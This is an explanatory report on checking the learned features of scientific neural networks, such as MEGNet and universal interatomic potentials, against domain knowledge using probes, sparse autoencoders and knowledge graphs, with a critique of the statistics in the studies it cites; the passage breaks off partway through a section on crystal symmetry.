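# Checking the Learned Features of Scientific Machine-Learning Models Against Domain Knowledge

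## What it means to check a learned feature against scientific knowledge

Researchers in chemistry, materials science, biology and physics train neural networks to predict quantities they would otherwise have to measure in a laboratory or calculate through long computations. Such a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and its prediction. Nobody specifies what these numbers stand for, and training adjusts them only to make the predictions accurate. A *learned feature* is one of these numbers, or a fixed combination of them, that may stand for a concept such as a chemical bond or a region of a protein. Checking a learned feature against domain knowledge means comparing where the feature is active with where the concept applies according to an outside reference. The reference is usually a *knowledge base*, an organised store of established facts that scientists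 built for other purposes.

*Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2018) presents a network called MEGNet. One version predicts a crystal's formation energy from the arrangement of its atoms. Formation energy is the change in energy when a material forms from its elements in their reference states, for instance table salt from sodium metal and chlorine gas. Suppose that one unit inside MEGNet takes high values for some crystals and low values for the rest, and that the crystals with high values are mostly magnetic. The training data contained energies but no labels for magnetism. The network may have learned a concept from physics, or the unit may follow something that magnetic crystals happen to share, such as the presence of iron.

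d’Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, took up this kind of question for MEGNet. They note that researchers generally answer it by hand. Someone looks at the inputs that produce the highest values, compares them with the inputs that produce the lowest, and writes down a label. The procedure is slow, and two people may well choose different labels for the same unit.

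### Inputs, embeddings and training labels

Scientific models take different kinds of input. Chemical language models receive a molecule as a string of characters, and protein language models receive a sequence of amino acids. Both learn by predicting parts of the input hidden during training. Single-cell models receive the activity of many genes in one cell. Models of crystals and of molecules in three dimensions usually receive a graph, in which each point (node) is an atom and links (edges) connect the atoms.

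A *graph neural network* computes its prediction by passing information along the edges. Reiser, Neubert and colleagues (2022), in *Graph neural networks for materials science and chemistry*, set out the scheme that most such models in these fields follow. Each atom v starts with a list of numbers h(v), which encodes at least its element. Each edge carries numbers e(v,w), for example the distance between atoms v and w. One round of message passing first collects a message for every atom,

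m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of v,

and then updates the atom with it:

h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v)).

M and U are functions that the network learns, usually small neural networks. After one round, an atom's numbers depend on its neighbours, and after two rounds they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours. Finally, a readout step pools all the atoms' numbers, for example by averaging them, and the network turns the result into a prediction.

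An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a model assigns to an input or part of it. An atom's embedding describes the atom in its surroundings, and the pooled embedding describes the whole material. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (Stepurko and Laulainen, 2026) studies one *interatomic potential*, a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them from their types and positions. This model assigns each atom 256 numbers at every layer.

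The input graph limits what can count as a finding. In molecular graphs, the edges are normally chemical bonds, and Reiser and colleagues list bond type, ring membership and aromaticity among the usual input features. A unit that tracks aromatic rings in such a network may only have carried an input forward. In crystals, however, bonds often have no unique definition, and software links atoms by distance. If a unit in a crystal model tracks bonds, the network has computed something that its input did not list.

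Training also requires known answers, and those in the largest datasets come from calculations. In materials science the usual method is *density functional theory* (DFT). The behaviour of electrons determines a material's energy, but the full quantum-mechanical equations for many interacting electrons take too much computation to solve for most materials. DFT instead uses the electron density, a function of three spatial coordinates, which in principle determines all the properties of the material's lowest-energy state. The part of the energy due to exchange and correlation between electrons has no known exact formula for real materials, so physicists approximate it, and their choice of approximation affects the result.

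The Materials Project, a free database that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched in 2011, publishes DFT results in bulk. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, counted 178,627 materials in it, and Berkeley Lab (2026) put the number above 200,000 by January 2026. Coverage varies greatly by property. Horton and colleagues list elastic constants for 12,128 entries and vibrational spectra for 1,521. Some training sets are far larger, such as the release of more than 110 million DFT calculations described in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024). According to Berkeley Lab, laboratory data exist for fewer than one percent of the compounds in the open scientific literature. The Materials Project thus supplies both the labels for training many models and the reference for checking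 them later.

### Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidate for a learned feature is a single neuron, meaning one entry of an embedding. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of this. The first is the choice of coordinates. Suppose a network stores two concepts, A and B, as A + B in one neuron and A − B in another. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but no information is lost, since adding the two neurons gives 2A and subtracting them gives 2B. The second cause is crowding, known as *superposition*. If a layer has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, the directions that stand for the concepts must overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up traces of others. This can still work when each concept is rare,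 because overlapping concepts then seldom occur in the same input.

In either case, researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and there are two common ways to find one. One is to train a *probe*, a separate predictor of a known property, on the model's embeddings while the model itself is frozen, or kept unchanged. The researcher runs many materials through the model, stores the embeddings, fits the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Stepurko and Laulainen, for example, use an 80/20 split. Researchers can use a probe to find only properties they named in advance. A flexible probe may also draw on hundreds of neurons at once, and then its success does not identify any single feature.

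A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The TopK version, which Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) use in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, consists of two equations:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′z + b′

The matrix W and the vector b give every dictionary unit a score for the embedding x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix W′ and the vector b′ then rebuild the embedding from the few units that remain, and training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) applies this method to embeddings of 768 numbers. Its dictionary has 6,144 units, eight times the length of the embedding,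 and at most 80 can be active for any one molecule.

Because so few units can be active at a time, the autoencoder does best when each unit represents an ingredient that recurs across many inputs. Researchers hope these ingredients are concepts a scientist would recognise. But the training objective doesn't refer to chemistry, and a dictionary can reconstruct embeddings well with units that match no known concept. Judging whether a unit is meaningful therefore requires a separate score.

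### Scoring a match

For a concept that either applies or does not, the usual scores are precision, recall and F1. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept. *Recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature fires on 50 atoms in a test set, and 40 of these are carbonyl oxygens (oxygen atoms with a double bond to carbon). The test set contains 80 carbonyl oxygens in total. Precision is 40/50 = 0.8, recall is 40/80 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. Kenneth and colleagues count a feature as a match if its F1 is at least 0.5, so this one would pass even though it misses half of the carbonyl oxygens.

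An F1 value also means little unless you know how common the concept is. A useless feature that fires on every atom has perfect recall. If the 80 carbonyl oxygens are among 100 atoms, its F1 is 0.89, well above that of the selective feature in the example. Among 10,000 atoms, its F1 drops to about 0.016. F1 also depends on the cut-off for "firing", because a feature's activation is a continuous number. A higher cut-off tends to raise precision and lower recall.

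Quantities such as density or energy call for other measures. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and records how closely a feature rises and falls with a property. It can mislead where properties move together. Along a row of the periodic table, atoms generally become smaller as their pull on electrons grows, so a feature that follows one of these trends will correlate with the other too. *R²* scores predictions, and is the usual measure for probes:

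R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the property)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time. Errors can still be sizeable when R² is high. At R² = 0.9, the typical error is about a third of the property's standard deviation, since the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

A low score from a linear probe can also mislead, because the embedding may still contain the property. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the difference between two independent concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0). A simple rule reads a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second, and fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept occurs in 5% of inputs, this rule reaches an R² of about 0.95 for each. The best linear fit to the same neuron reaches 0.5, however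 rare the concepts are.

### Four claims and their evidence

A good score can support any of four claims, from weakest to strongest: a property is decodable, a single feature aligns with it, the model uses that feature, and the match predicts results outside the reference.

A property is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the embeddings of examples that the probe has not seen. The evidence has to include two comparisons. A *composition baseline* predicts the property using only which elements a material contains and in what proportions. It cannot distinguish diamond from graphite, so a probe that beats it must be using information about structure. A *random-weight control* repeats the whole test on an untrained copy of the model. This control is demanding because even an untrained network mixes information about elements and distances into its embeddings, and a good probe can recover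 a lot of it. Only the difference between the trained and untrained scores can be attributed to training. Stepurko and Laulainen run both comparisons and state that decodability does not show whether a model uses the information to predict energies or forces.

A feature is *aligned* with a concept if that single feature is active where the concept applies and inactive elsewhere. F1 or correlation can show this if the researcher measures it on examples that weren't used to pick the feature, because the best of several thousand candidates will look good partly by luck. Features from a random model or a random dictionary should also score clearly worse. Alignment is stricter than decodability because it rules out concepts that a probe can assemble only from many neurons. But it is still a correlation, and later layers of the network might ignore the feature.

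Testing whether the model *uses* a feature requires an intervention. The most common is *ablation*, which means setting the feature to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers set one entry of z to zero, rebuild the embedding from the remaining entries, and run the rest of the model. Cohen and colleagues do this with a model that can turn an embedding back into a molecule, so they can see the effect as a change in chemical structure. The output almost always changes somewhat, because the reconstruction x̂ differs from x even with no feature removed. For an ablation to be convincing, researchers need to compare the result with the untouched reconstruction and find a specific effect. In the MEGNet example, removing a unit for magnetism should shift the predicted energies of magnetic crystals, barely change those of other crystals, and have a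 larger effect than removing an arbitrary unit of similar strength.

The strongest claim is *predictive*, meaning that scientists can use the match to learn something the reference does not contain. In the F1 example, the feature fired on ten atoms that were not carbonyl oxygens. These are errors, because the definition of a carbonyl group determines the correct label for every atom. A protein database, however, may omit a property that a protein has, so an activation outside the label could be an error in the feature or a gap in the database. F1 penalises both equally. d’Aquin and Klochko likewise note that when a feature matches nothing, the method that extracted it may be at fault, or the knowledge graph (a knowledge base stored as entities joined by named relations) may be incomplete. Researchers need new evidence to decide between these explanations, such as an experiment, a new calculation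 or a later edition of the database, and they should fix their prediction before seeing that evidence.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale with six levels. The first three are that the embedding encodes the feature, that the feature can be read from it accurately, and that the feature's direction has been identified. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the embedding without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour as expected, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the network's response to changes that were not used to fit the account. Even the sixth level concerns only the network. An explanation could predict MEGNet's output perfectly and still be wrong about crystals wherever MEGNet is wrong, so a scientific claim also needs to be checked against nature. Shi and colleagues warn against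 assuming that each level implies the one before, and the same caution applies to the four claims, since a model may rely heavily on a feature that matches no textbook concept.

### Concepts older than the models

Science suits this kind of test because its concepts predate the models. Chemists defined functional groups (recurring clusters of atoms such as the carbonyl group) long before anyone trained a network on molecules. Kenneth and colleagues write such definitions as search patterns that a computer can apply to any molecule. The resulting labels are easy to produce and do not depend on the model or on the judgement of the person interpreting it. For a general language model, by contrast, researchers usually do not know which features to expect, and often judge a feature by how well a verbal description predicts its activations.

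However, an independent concept does not guarantee an independent test. Kenneth and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both start from the concern that chemical language models may learn patterns in text and little chemistry. SMILES, the standard text notation for molecules, allows many spellings of the same molecule. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. If the test set uses a single standard spelling for each molecule, a feature that detects a sequence of characters and a feature that detects a group of atoms can have the same F1 score. Rewriting the molecules in other valid spellings can distinguish the two features.

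In materials science, the weak point is the reference data. DFT requires a perfectly ordered crystal, so the Materials Project represents many disordered compounds by ordered approximations. The database also has known errors, most clearly in the band gap, the energy that separates a material's filled electron states from its empty ones. Stepurko and Laulainen note that its DFT band gaps are roughly 30 to 50 percent below experimental values, and that a probe trained on them reproduces the bias. A feature that matched the DFT values perfectly would have the same error, and only a comparison with measured gaps would reveal it. Horton and colleagues report that the Materials Project is developing more accurate band gap calculations.

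## A formation-energy network checked against a knowledge graph of materials

D’Aquin and Klochko used a small classifier to search a knowledge graph for properties that distinguish the materials with high activations in MEGNet's units, instead of labelling the units by hand.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced automatic matching of this kind for networks that recognise images. They assembled pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours. For each unit, they kept the image positions with the top 0.5 percent of activations and compared them with every concept. Their score, intersection over union, divides the area where the unit and concept overlap by the total area they cover. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.08.

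Bau and colleagues also rotated a layer of 256 units at random, which made each new unit a mixture of all the old ones but preserved the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, so concepts in that network lined up with individual units far more often than with arbitrary directions.

### From a unit to a definition

d’Aquin and Klochko worked with a pretrained MEGNet and the nearly 70,000 materials in its reference dataset. For each unit, they rank the materials by activation and keep the 20 highest and the 20 lowest. They then look up these 40 materials in a knowledge graph that combines data from the Materials Project with data on the chemical elements from a software library called Mendeleev. The search follows up to two relations. One step from a material leads to its number of atoms or its magnetisation. Two steps lead to an element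 that the material includes and on to, say, that element's electron affinity, the energy change when a free atom gains an electron. A material with several elements gets the average of their values.

The last step is to train a *decision tree*, a classifier that sorts examples by a sequence of yes-or-no conditions, to tell the high group from the low group. The training algorithm tries thresholds on all the properties and keeps the condition that separates the groups best. A tree of depth 1 has a single condition, such as "the material includes more than three elements". Each further level adds a condition to every branch. If a shallow tree classifies most of the 40 materials correctly, its conditions approximately define the unit. The tree's accuracy measures how interpretable the unit is in terms of this graph.

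Deeper trees give fuller definitions. d'Aquin and Klochko illustrate this with a language model that predicts from a painter's biography whether a major museum exhibits the painter's work, using DBpedia, a general knowledge graph, as the reference. For one unit, a depth-3 tree first tests whether the painter belonged to the socialist realism movement, then tests the painter's era and connection with Romania. It is right for 92.5 percent of the painters. Another tree, right for 95 percent, mainly separates Italian from Spanish painters.

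For MEGNet, d'Aquin and Klochko compared three sources of units. The baseline was the raw activations of the neurons. For layers that hold a separate list of numbers for each atom, they averaged over the atoms.

A *self-organising map* instead groups similar embeddings around prototypes. It is a grid of 5 × 5 units, each of which stores a prototype W of the same length as the embedding. Training takes one embedding X at a time, finds the unit with the closest prototype, and moves the prototypes towards X:

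W′ = W + θ · α · (X − W)

The learning rate α is small, and θ is 1 for the closest unit and shrinks with distance across the grid, so neighbouring units end up with similar prototypes. A unit's activation is the distance between its prototype and a material's embedding, so a low value means a close match. This reversal doesn't affect the accuracy, because the tree only has to separate low activations from high ones.

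The third source is a sparse autoencoder with three times as many units as the layer has neurons. Unlike the TopK version, it enforces sparsity by penalising units during training when their average activation departs from a target of 0.001. Each unit's activation is a weighted combination of neurons passed through a sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid preserves order, a unit's 20 highest and 20 lowest materials are the same as those of the weighted combination. The tree test therefore treats each unit as a direction. d'Aquin and Klochko found the autoencoders harder to train well than the maps.

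### Scores in seven layers

MEGNet passes a material through three blocks of message passing and then through output layers. Besides the numbers for each atom, it keeps a list for the material as a whole. According to Gouvêa, De Breuck and colleagues (2025), in *Combining feature-based approaches with graph neural networks and symbolic regression*, who interpret MEGNet by another method, the two output layers have 32 and 16 neurons by default. Because the narrowest layer has only 16 units, d’Aquin and Klochko average the 16 best depth-1 trees for each method and layer:

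| Layer | Raw activations | Self-organising map | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Second block, atoms | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Second block, whole material | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Third block, atoms | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| Third block, whole material | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Output, 32 neurons | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Output, 16 neurons | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

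Both extraction methods score higher than the raw activations in every layer, and the map scores highest in six of the seven. d'Aquin and Klochko conclude that both methods extract features that tend to be interpretable, even with a limited graph. They also call the raw activations more interpretable than random, but they report no random comparison. Guessing would be right half the time, since the groups are equal in size, but a tree that picks the best threshold from many properties will do better than that even if none of the properties is relevant.

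How much better depends first on whether the trees were scored on the same materials they were trained on. The paper describes no materials held back for testing. The painter results fit scoring on the training examples, because 92.5 percent is 37 out of 40 and 95 percent is 38 out of 40. A separate test set of eight or ten painters could not produce 92.5 percent, although cross-validation, in which every example takes a turn in the test set, could. If the trees were scored on their training examples, the steady rise in accuracy that d'Aquin and Klochko report from depth 1 to depth 5 is weak evidence of anything, because extra conditions can never lower that score and a tree of depth 5 can have 32 end points for 40 materials.

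The average 0.743, which appears three times in the table, is also inconsistent with 16 accuracies measured on 40 materials each. Such an average would be a multiple of 1/640, and the multiples nearest 0.743 round to 0.742 and 0.744. Some trees may have had fewer than 40 usable materials, or the score may not be plain accuracy, since the paper uses "accuracy" and "precision" for the same figures.

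### How well an irrelevant property can do

The paper gives no chance level, so the calculations below were added for this report. They assume that the scores are accuracies on the 40 training materials.

A numerical property unrelated to the unit puts the 40 materials in a random order. We can go through them from the lowest value to the highest, adding 1 to a running count for each material from the low group and subtracting 1 for each from the high group. If the threshold falls where the count is s, the tree classifies 20 + s materials correctly. An accuracy of 75 percent (30 out of 40) requires the count to reach +10 somewhere, or −10 if the tree assigns small values to the high group.

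There are C(40,20) possible orders, about 138 billion, and in all of them the count ends at 0. To find how many reach +10, reverse every step after the count first gets there. The count now ends at +20, which takes 30 steps up and 10 down. Every sequence with 30 steps up and 10 down arises in this way exactly once, and there are C(40,30) of them, about 848 million. Adding the equally likely case of −10 gives

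2 · C(40,30) / C(40,20) ≈ 0.0123.

A single irrelevant property therefore reaches 75 percent accuracy about once in 80 tries. Among 100 independent irrelevant properties, the probability that at least one reaches 75 percent is 1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹⁰⁰, or about 71 percent. This probability falls to 11 percent for an accuracy of 80 percent and to 0.6 percent for 85 percent.

Averaging only the 16 best units adds a second round of selection, which favours methods that produce more units. The effect is clearest in the last output layer, which has 16 neurons, so the baseline average includes all of them. The map's average uses the best 16 of 25 units, and the autoencoder's uses the best 16 of 48. If all these units were meaningless and the graph contained 100 independent properties, the expected averages would be about 75 percent for the neurons, 77 percent for the map and 78 percent for the autoencoder.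 The reported figures are 74, 78 and 79 percent.

The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes 100 independent properties and nobody knows the effective number in the graph. Assuming 30 instead lowers the figure for the neurons to about 73 percent. Real trees would also score slightly lower, since the standard training algorithm optimises the purity of the groups rather than accuracy. Still, the scores for this layer give no good reason to think that its units match anything in the graph, or that the autoencoder improved on the neurons.

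Selection cannot explain the map's results in the other layers, because the map has only 25 units per layer, fewer than the autoencoder, and most of its averages are around 85 percent. But the map has another advantage, which is that the 20 materials closest to a prototype are close in every coordinate of the embedding and so probably resemble one another. The top 20 for a single neuron need to be similar in only one coordinate. If each group consisted of five families of four near-identical materials, the test would have only ten independent cases. An irrelevant property that is constant within each family would then have a 36 percent chance of separating the groups with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 0.1 percent for 40 unrelated materials. Using the embeddings of randomly chosen materials as prototypes would show how much of the map's lead comes from grouping similar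 materials.

Even a match that is not due to chance may be weak, because the test uses only the 20 materials that activate a unit most and the 20 that activate it least, out of 70,000. Suppose that a unit's activation and a property both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, so that the property accounts for 9 percent of the variation in activation. The two groups differ so much in activation that a single threshold on the property would still classify about 88 percent of the 40 materials correctly, more than any average in the table. A unit can therefore get a high score with a definition that fails for most materials.

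Better tests would be easy to run. The materials ranked 21st to 40th from each end could serve as a test set for the tree. Shuffling the "high" and "low" labels and repeating the whole search many times would give a chance level that accounts for the overlaps among the actual properties. Randomly rotating the neurons, as Bau and colleagues did, and rerunning the trees would show whether the trees fit the original neurons better than random combinations of them. An untrained MEGNet could serve as the random-weight control.

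### What the chosen properties stand for

d’Aquin and Klochko list the properties that the depth-1 trees use most often, up to three for each method and layer. For the raw neurons, electron affinity is on the list in five of the seven layers, and for the autoencoder in three. For the map, the number of elements in the material appears in four layers, and so does magnetisation in one form or another.

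d’Aquin and Klochko consider electron affinity a sensible match because it is an energy associated with atoms and the network predicts an energy. It does matter for ionic compounds such as table salt, in which chlorine takes an electron from sodium. But the halogens, the group of elements that includes chlorine, have the highest electron affinities of all. A threshold on the average electron affinity may amount to little more than "contains a halogen".

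The abundance of the elements in the Earth's crust is on the list for the raw neurons in four layers. An element's abundance cannot affect the energy of a crystal. But oxygen makes up nearly half of the crust by weight and silicon more than a quarter, and all other elements are much rarer. A high average abundance therefore mostly means that a material contains oxygen or silicon, and oxides tend to have strongly negative formation energies. Crustal abundance is probably a *proxy*, a property that matches the unit only because it correlates with another property. Abundance in seawater, which the map's trees use in two layers, would pick out oxygen and hydrogen in the same way. Other entries, such as the uncertainty in an element's atomic weight, look just as accidental.

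A condition can pass every test for chance and still be only a proxy for what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to oxygen, a condition on crustal abundance will keep predicting its activations accurately on new materials, because oxygen is abundant in the crust. To tell the two apart, researchers need materials that meet one condition but not the other, such as silicon carbide, which has a high average abundance but no oxygen.

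Many of the properties are also nearly the same as one another, including six measures of atomic radius and two scales of electronegativity, the strength with which an atom attracts electrons in a bond. With 40 materials, one or two borderline cases can decide which of several similar properties ends up in the definition. Of the 62 entries, 42 are averages over a material's elements and another five are the number of elements. All of these depend only on which elements are present. If the graph records each element once per material, they are identical for the iron oxides FeO and Fe₂O₃. Such matches are evidence that units respond to composition, but they don't show whether the network has learned anything about structure.

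Missing data can also produce matches. d'Aquin and Klochko drop a property if more than half of its values are missing and otherwise replace the missing values with zeros. One listed property is the energy of the lowest empty electron state above the band gap. Metals have no band gap, so they have no value for this property. A tree that appears to use this energy may only be separating metals from other materials.

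The properties include formation energy, which the map's trees in the first block use often. The network was trained to predict formation energy, so a unit that follows it shows only that the network has learned what it was trained to predict. The properties also include energy above the hull, which is calculated from formation energies and measures how far a material is from the most stable combination of competing phases. Any other property correlated with formation energy can enter a definition for the same reason, so removing the energies from the graph would not solve the problem. A stricter comparison would pair high-activation and low-activation materials that have similar formation energies.

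### Formulas in place of thresholds

Gouvêa and colleagues relate units in MEGNet to known properties over the whole range of activations. Their software, MatterVial, takes numbers from inside several pretrained networks and passes them to a conventional predictor that otherwise uses descriptors designed by scientists. To interpret one of these learned features, they first train a separate model, which combines many decision trees, on 106,113 crystals to predict the feature from more than a thousand standard descriptors. They keep the 30 descriptors that contribute most to the prediction. They then use *symbolic regression* to search for a formula of up to five terms that reproduces the feature from these descriptors, using operations such as products, roots and exponentials.

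Gouvêa and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the heat of formation of perovskites, a large family of crystals with a common structure. The most important feature in one version of the model came from MEGNet's formation-energy network, and the formula for it reached an R² of 0.91. This is much stronger evidence than separating two extremes, because a property with a correlation of 0.3 would pass the tree test at 88 percent but has an R² of only 0.09. They connect the feature with large differences in electronegativity between the elements, which favour ionic bonding, and with a small share of d electrons, the outer electrons typical of transition metals.

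Researchers can read too much into a formula. The formula for one feature from ROOST, a network that receives only a material's composition, has an R² of 0.20, so it leaves four-fifths of the feature's variation unexplained. Gouvêa and colleagues still read it as a rule that perovskites of heavier and more diverse elements are less stable. Proxies also appear here. In the version of the model with the MEGNet feature, the descriptor most correlated with the 20 most important features is the share of nitrogen, at 0.348. The average space-group number of the pure elements, a catalogue number for the symmetry of their crystals, is nearly as correlated, at 0.339.

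The formulas fit less well as the predictions improve. Adding features from ORB, an interatomic potential, cut the prediction error from 0.064 to 0.039 eV per unit cell, and the formula for the new top feature had an R² of 0.84. Also adding features from coGN, a graph network trained on the perovskites themselves, reduced the error to 0.031 eV and the R² to 0.70. Gouvêa and colleagues infer that existing descriptors are too limited to capture what stronger networks learn. Another possible explanation is that a stronger network may represent familiar concepts but spread them over several units, so that no single unit fits a formula well.

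In a further experiment, Gouvêa and colleagues fed formulas derived from the features back into the predictor. The error dropped from 0.0313 to 0.0288 eV, still slightly higher than the 0.0271 eV of coGN alone. They say this confirms that the method can capture "causally relevant physical information". The improvement shows that the formulas help to predict heats of formation, but it is not evidence about cause in either the crystals or the networks, because nobody changed a feature inside a network and observed the effect. d'Aquin and Klochko didn't do this either, so neither study shows that a network uses the matched features.

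### Units that match nothing

d’Aquin and Klochko suggest that unmatched units may be the most valuable product of their method, since some could expose gaps in the graph. d’Aquin (2025), in *On the role of knowledge graphs in AI-based scientific discovery*, makes the broader case that science needs to bring what neural networks learn implicitly together with the explicit knowledge in such graphs.

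Finding gaps this way requires recognising failures reliably. If a meaningless unit can score 75 percent, a moderate score does not show whether a unit has a poor definition or none. A shuffled-label test would show what score to expect by chance. A unit that scores below that level could then go through a wider search like MatterVial's, whose descriptors include bond angles, packing density and the number of neighbours around each atom. A missing concept would become a serious possibility only if that search also failed, and even then the unit might be a mixture of several known concepts.

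The reference has some known gaps. Azócar Guzmán, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ontology-based knowledge graph infrastructure for interoperable atomistic simulation data* that databases such as the Materials Project were developed around bulk materials and describe crystal defects much less systematically. Their own knowledge graph covers defects and has nearly 8,000 simulated samples so far. The gap probably matters little for MEGNet, which was trained on the Materials Project's ideal crystals and so had little opportunity to learn about defects. It matters more for interatomic potentials, which researchers use to simulate materials whose atoms are out of place.

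## Crystal properties read from interatomic potentials

Researchers use interatomic potentials to simulate how atoms move. The force on each atom depends on how the energy E changes with the atom's position r: F = −∂E/∂r. A simulation repeatedly calculates these forces and moves the atoms accordingly. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), researchers have relied on such potentials for more than 60 years. Machine-learned potentials are neural networks fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations, usually DFT. A *universal* potential covers most of the periodic table, so the same network can simulate a metal, a salt or a battery material.

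The training data normally give the energy of each arrangement, the force on every atom, and the stress, which describes how the energy changes when the whole crystal is stretched or squeezed. They include no labels for band gaps or symmetry. Stepurko and Laulainen argue that a network must represent composition, local bonding and long-range structure to reproduce energies across all of chemistry. The electrons that determine the energy also determine the band gap, so a good representation for one may help with the other, though this is not guaranteed. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, point out that the energy constrains an embedding only weakly. In principle, a network could store the energy in one number of the embedding and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the structure.

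### Two potentials and nine properties

Stepurko and Laulainen probed Orbital Materials' ORB-v3 and Meta's UMA-S. They ran 154,875 Materials Project crystals through both frozen networks and averaged the atom features and the edge features at each layer. Their main probe was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The composition baseline used the same XGBoost setup, but its input was 132 statistics about the elements in the chemical formula.

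The first five properties in the table were not part of the training objective. Scores are R², except for the three categorical properties (metal or insulator, magnetic or not, and crystal system), which use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The untrained columns show the random-weight control, with each untrained network scored at its own best layer.

| Property | Composition only | ORB-v3 untrained | ORB-v3 trained | UMA-S untrained | UMA-S trained |
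|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 0.698 | 0.627 | 0.890 | 0.634 | 0.907 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.958 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.816 | 0.797 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.839 |
| Metal or insulator | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.914 |
| Magnetic or not | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| Crystal system | 0.520 | 0.681 | 0.622 | 0.661 | 0.817 |
| Density | 0.888 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.945 | 0.983 |
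| Energy above hull | 0.296 | 0.684 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.960 |
| Formation energy | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.990 | 0.912 | 0.990 |

Both trained networks beat the composition baseline on every property. The margin is small for magnetism, so most of the probe's accuracy on that property could come from the list of elements.

Some properties lie further outside the training objective than others. The bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, is B = V · d²E/dV², where E is the energy and V is the volume. Anyone can calculate it from an interatomic potential by compressing a simulated crystal and recording the stress. The band gap lies further outside the objective, because the energy as a function of atomic positions does not determine it. The probes reach an R² of 0.89 to 0.91 for the band gap, against 0.70 for composition. About 47 percent of the test crystals are metals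 with a gap of zero, so part of this score could come from distinguishing metals from non-metals. On the non-metals alone, R² is still 0.86 for ORB-v3 and 0.88 for UMA-S.

The probes predict energy above hull with an R² of about 0.95, but their typical errors are 103 meV per atom with ORB-v3 and 90 with UMA-S. Stepurko and Laulainen compare these errors with known metastable inorganic crystals, 90 percent of which lie within 67 meV per atom of the hull. The probes are accurate enough to pick promising candidates from a long list, but not to determine whether a particular crystal near the hull is stable.

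### What training adds

Stepurko and Laulainen compare each trained network with its untrained copy at the layer where the trained one does best. At that layer, training raises R² by 0.38 to 0.41 for energy above hull and by 0.27 to 0.30 for band gap, but by only 0.03 to 0.06 for density, bulk modulus and magnetic-moment density.

The choice of layer favours the trained network. If each untrained network uses its own best layer, the gain for energy above hull shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.29. An untrained network then reaches about 0.68, far above the composition baseline's 0.30, so more than half of the trained networks' advantage over composition comes from the structure in the input and the way the architecture mixes it. For band gap, the untrained networks do worse than the composition baseline, so composition is the harder comparison, but the trained networks still beat it by about 0.2.

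When R² is close to 1, a small gain can also mean a large drop in error. At the same layer, training raises ORB-v3's R² for density from 0.952 to 0.982. The unexplained share of the variance falls from 0.048 to 0.018, which cuts the typical error by 39 percent. For band gap, R² rises much more, from 0.618 to 0.890, but the error falls by only slightly more, 46 percent. By this measure, training helps with density almost as much as with band gap.

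Density is still poor evidence of a learned concept, since it follows from the atomic masses and the volume of the unit cell (the repeating block of the crystal), which the input determines. Stepurko and Laulainen also trained a small graph network from scratch on 20,000 labelled crystals. It reached an R² of 0.996 for density, while probes trained on the same number of embeddings reached 0.92 to 0.93. Density was harder to recover from the potentials' embeddings than from the original structure. For band gap, the small network's R² was 0.22 to 0.24 lower than the probes'.

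### A shortcut through the database's orientation

Crystals are sorted by symmetry into seven crystal systems, from triclinic (the least symmetric) to cubic. Rotating a crystal changes part of UMA-S's embedding but not the crystal's system. The embedding changes because UMA-S is *equivariant*, meaning that some of its internal quantities have a direction and rotate with the crystal. Each atom has 128 channels of nine numbers. In each channel, one number is unaffected by rotation, three form a vector, and five describe how stretched or flattened the atom's surroundings are and in which direction.

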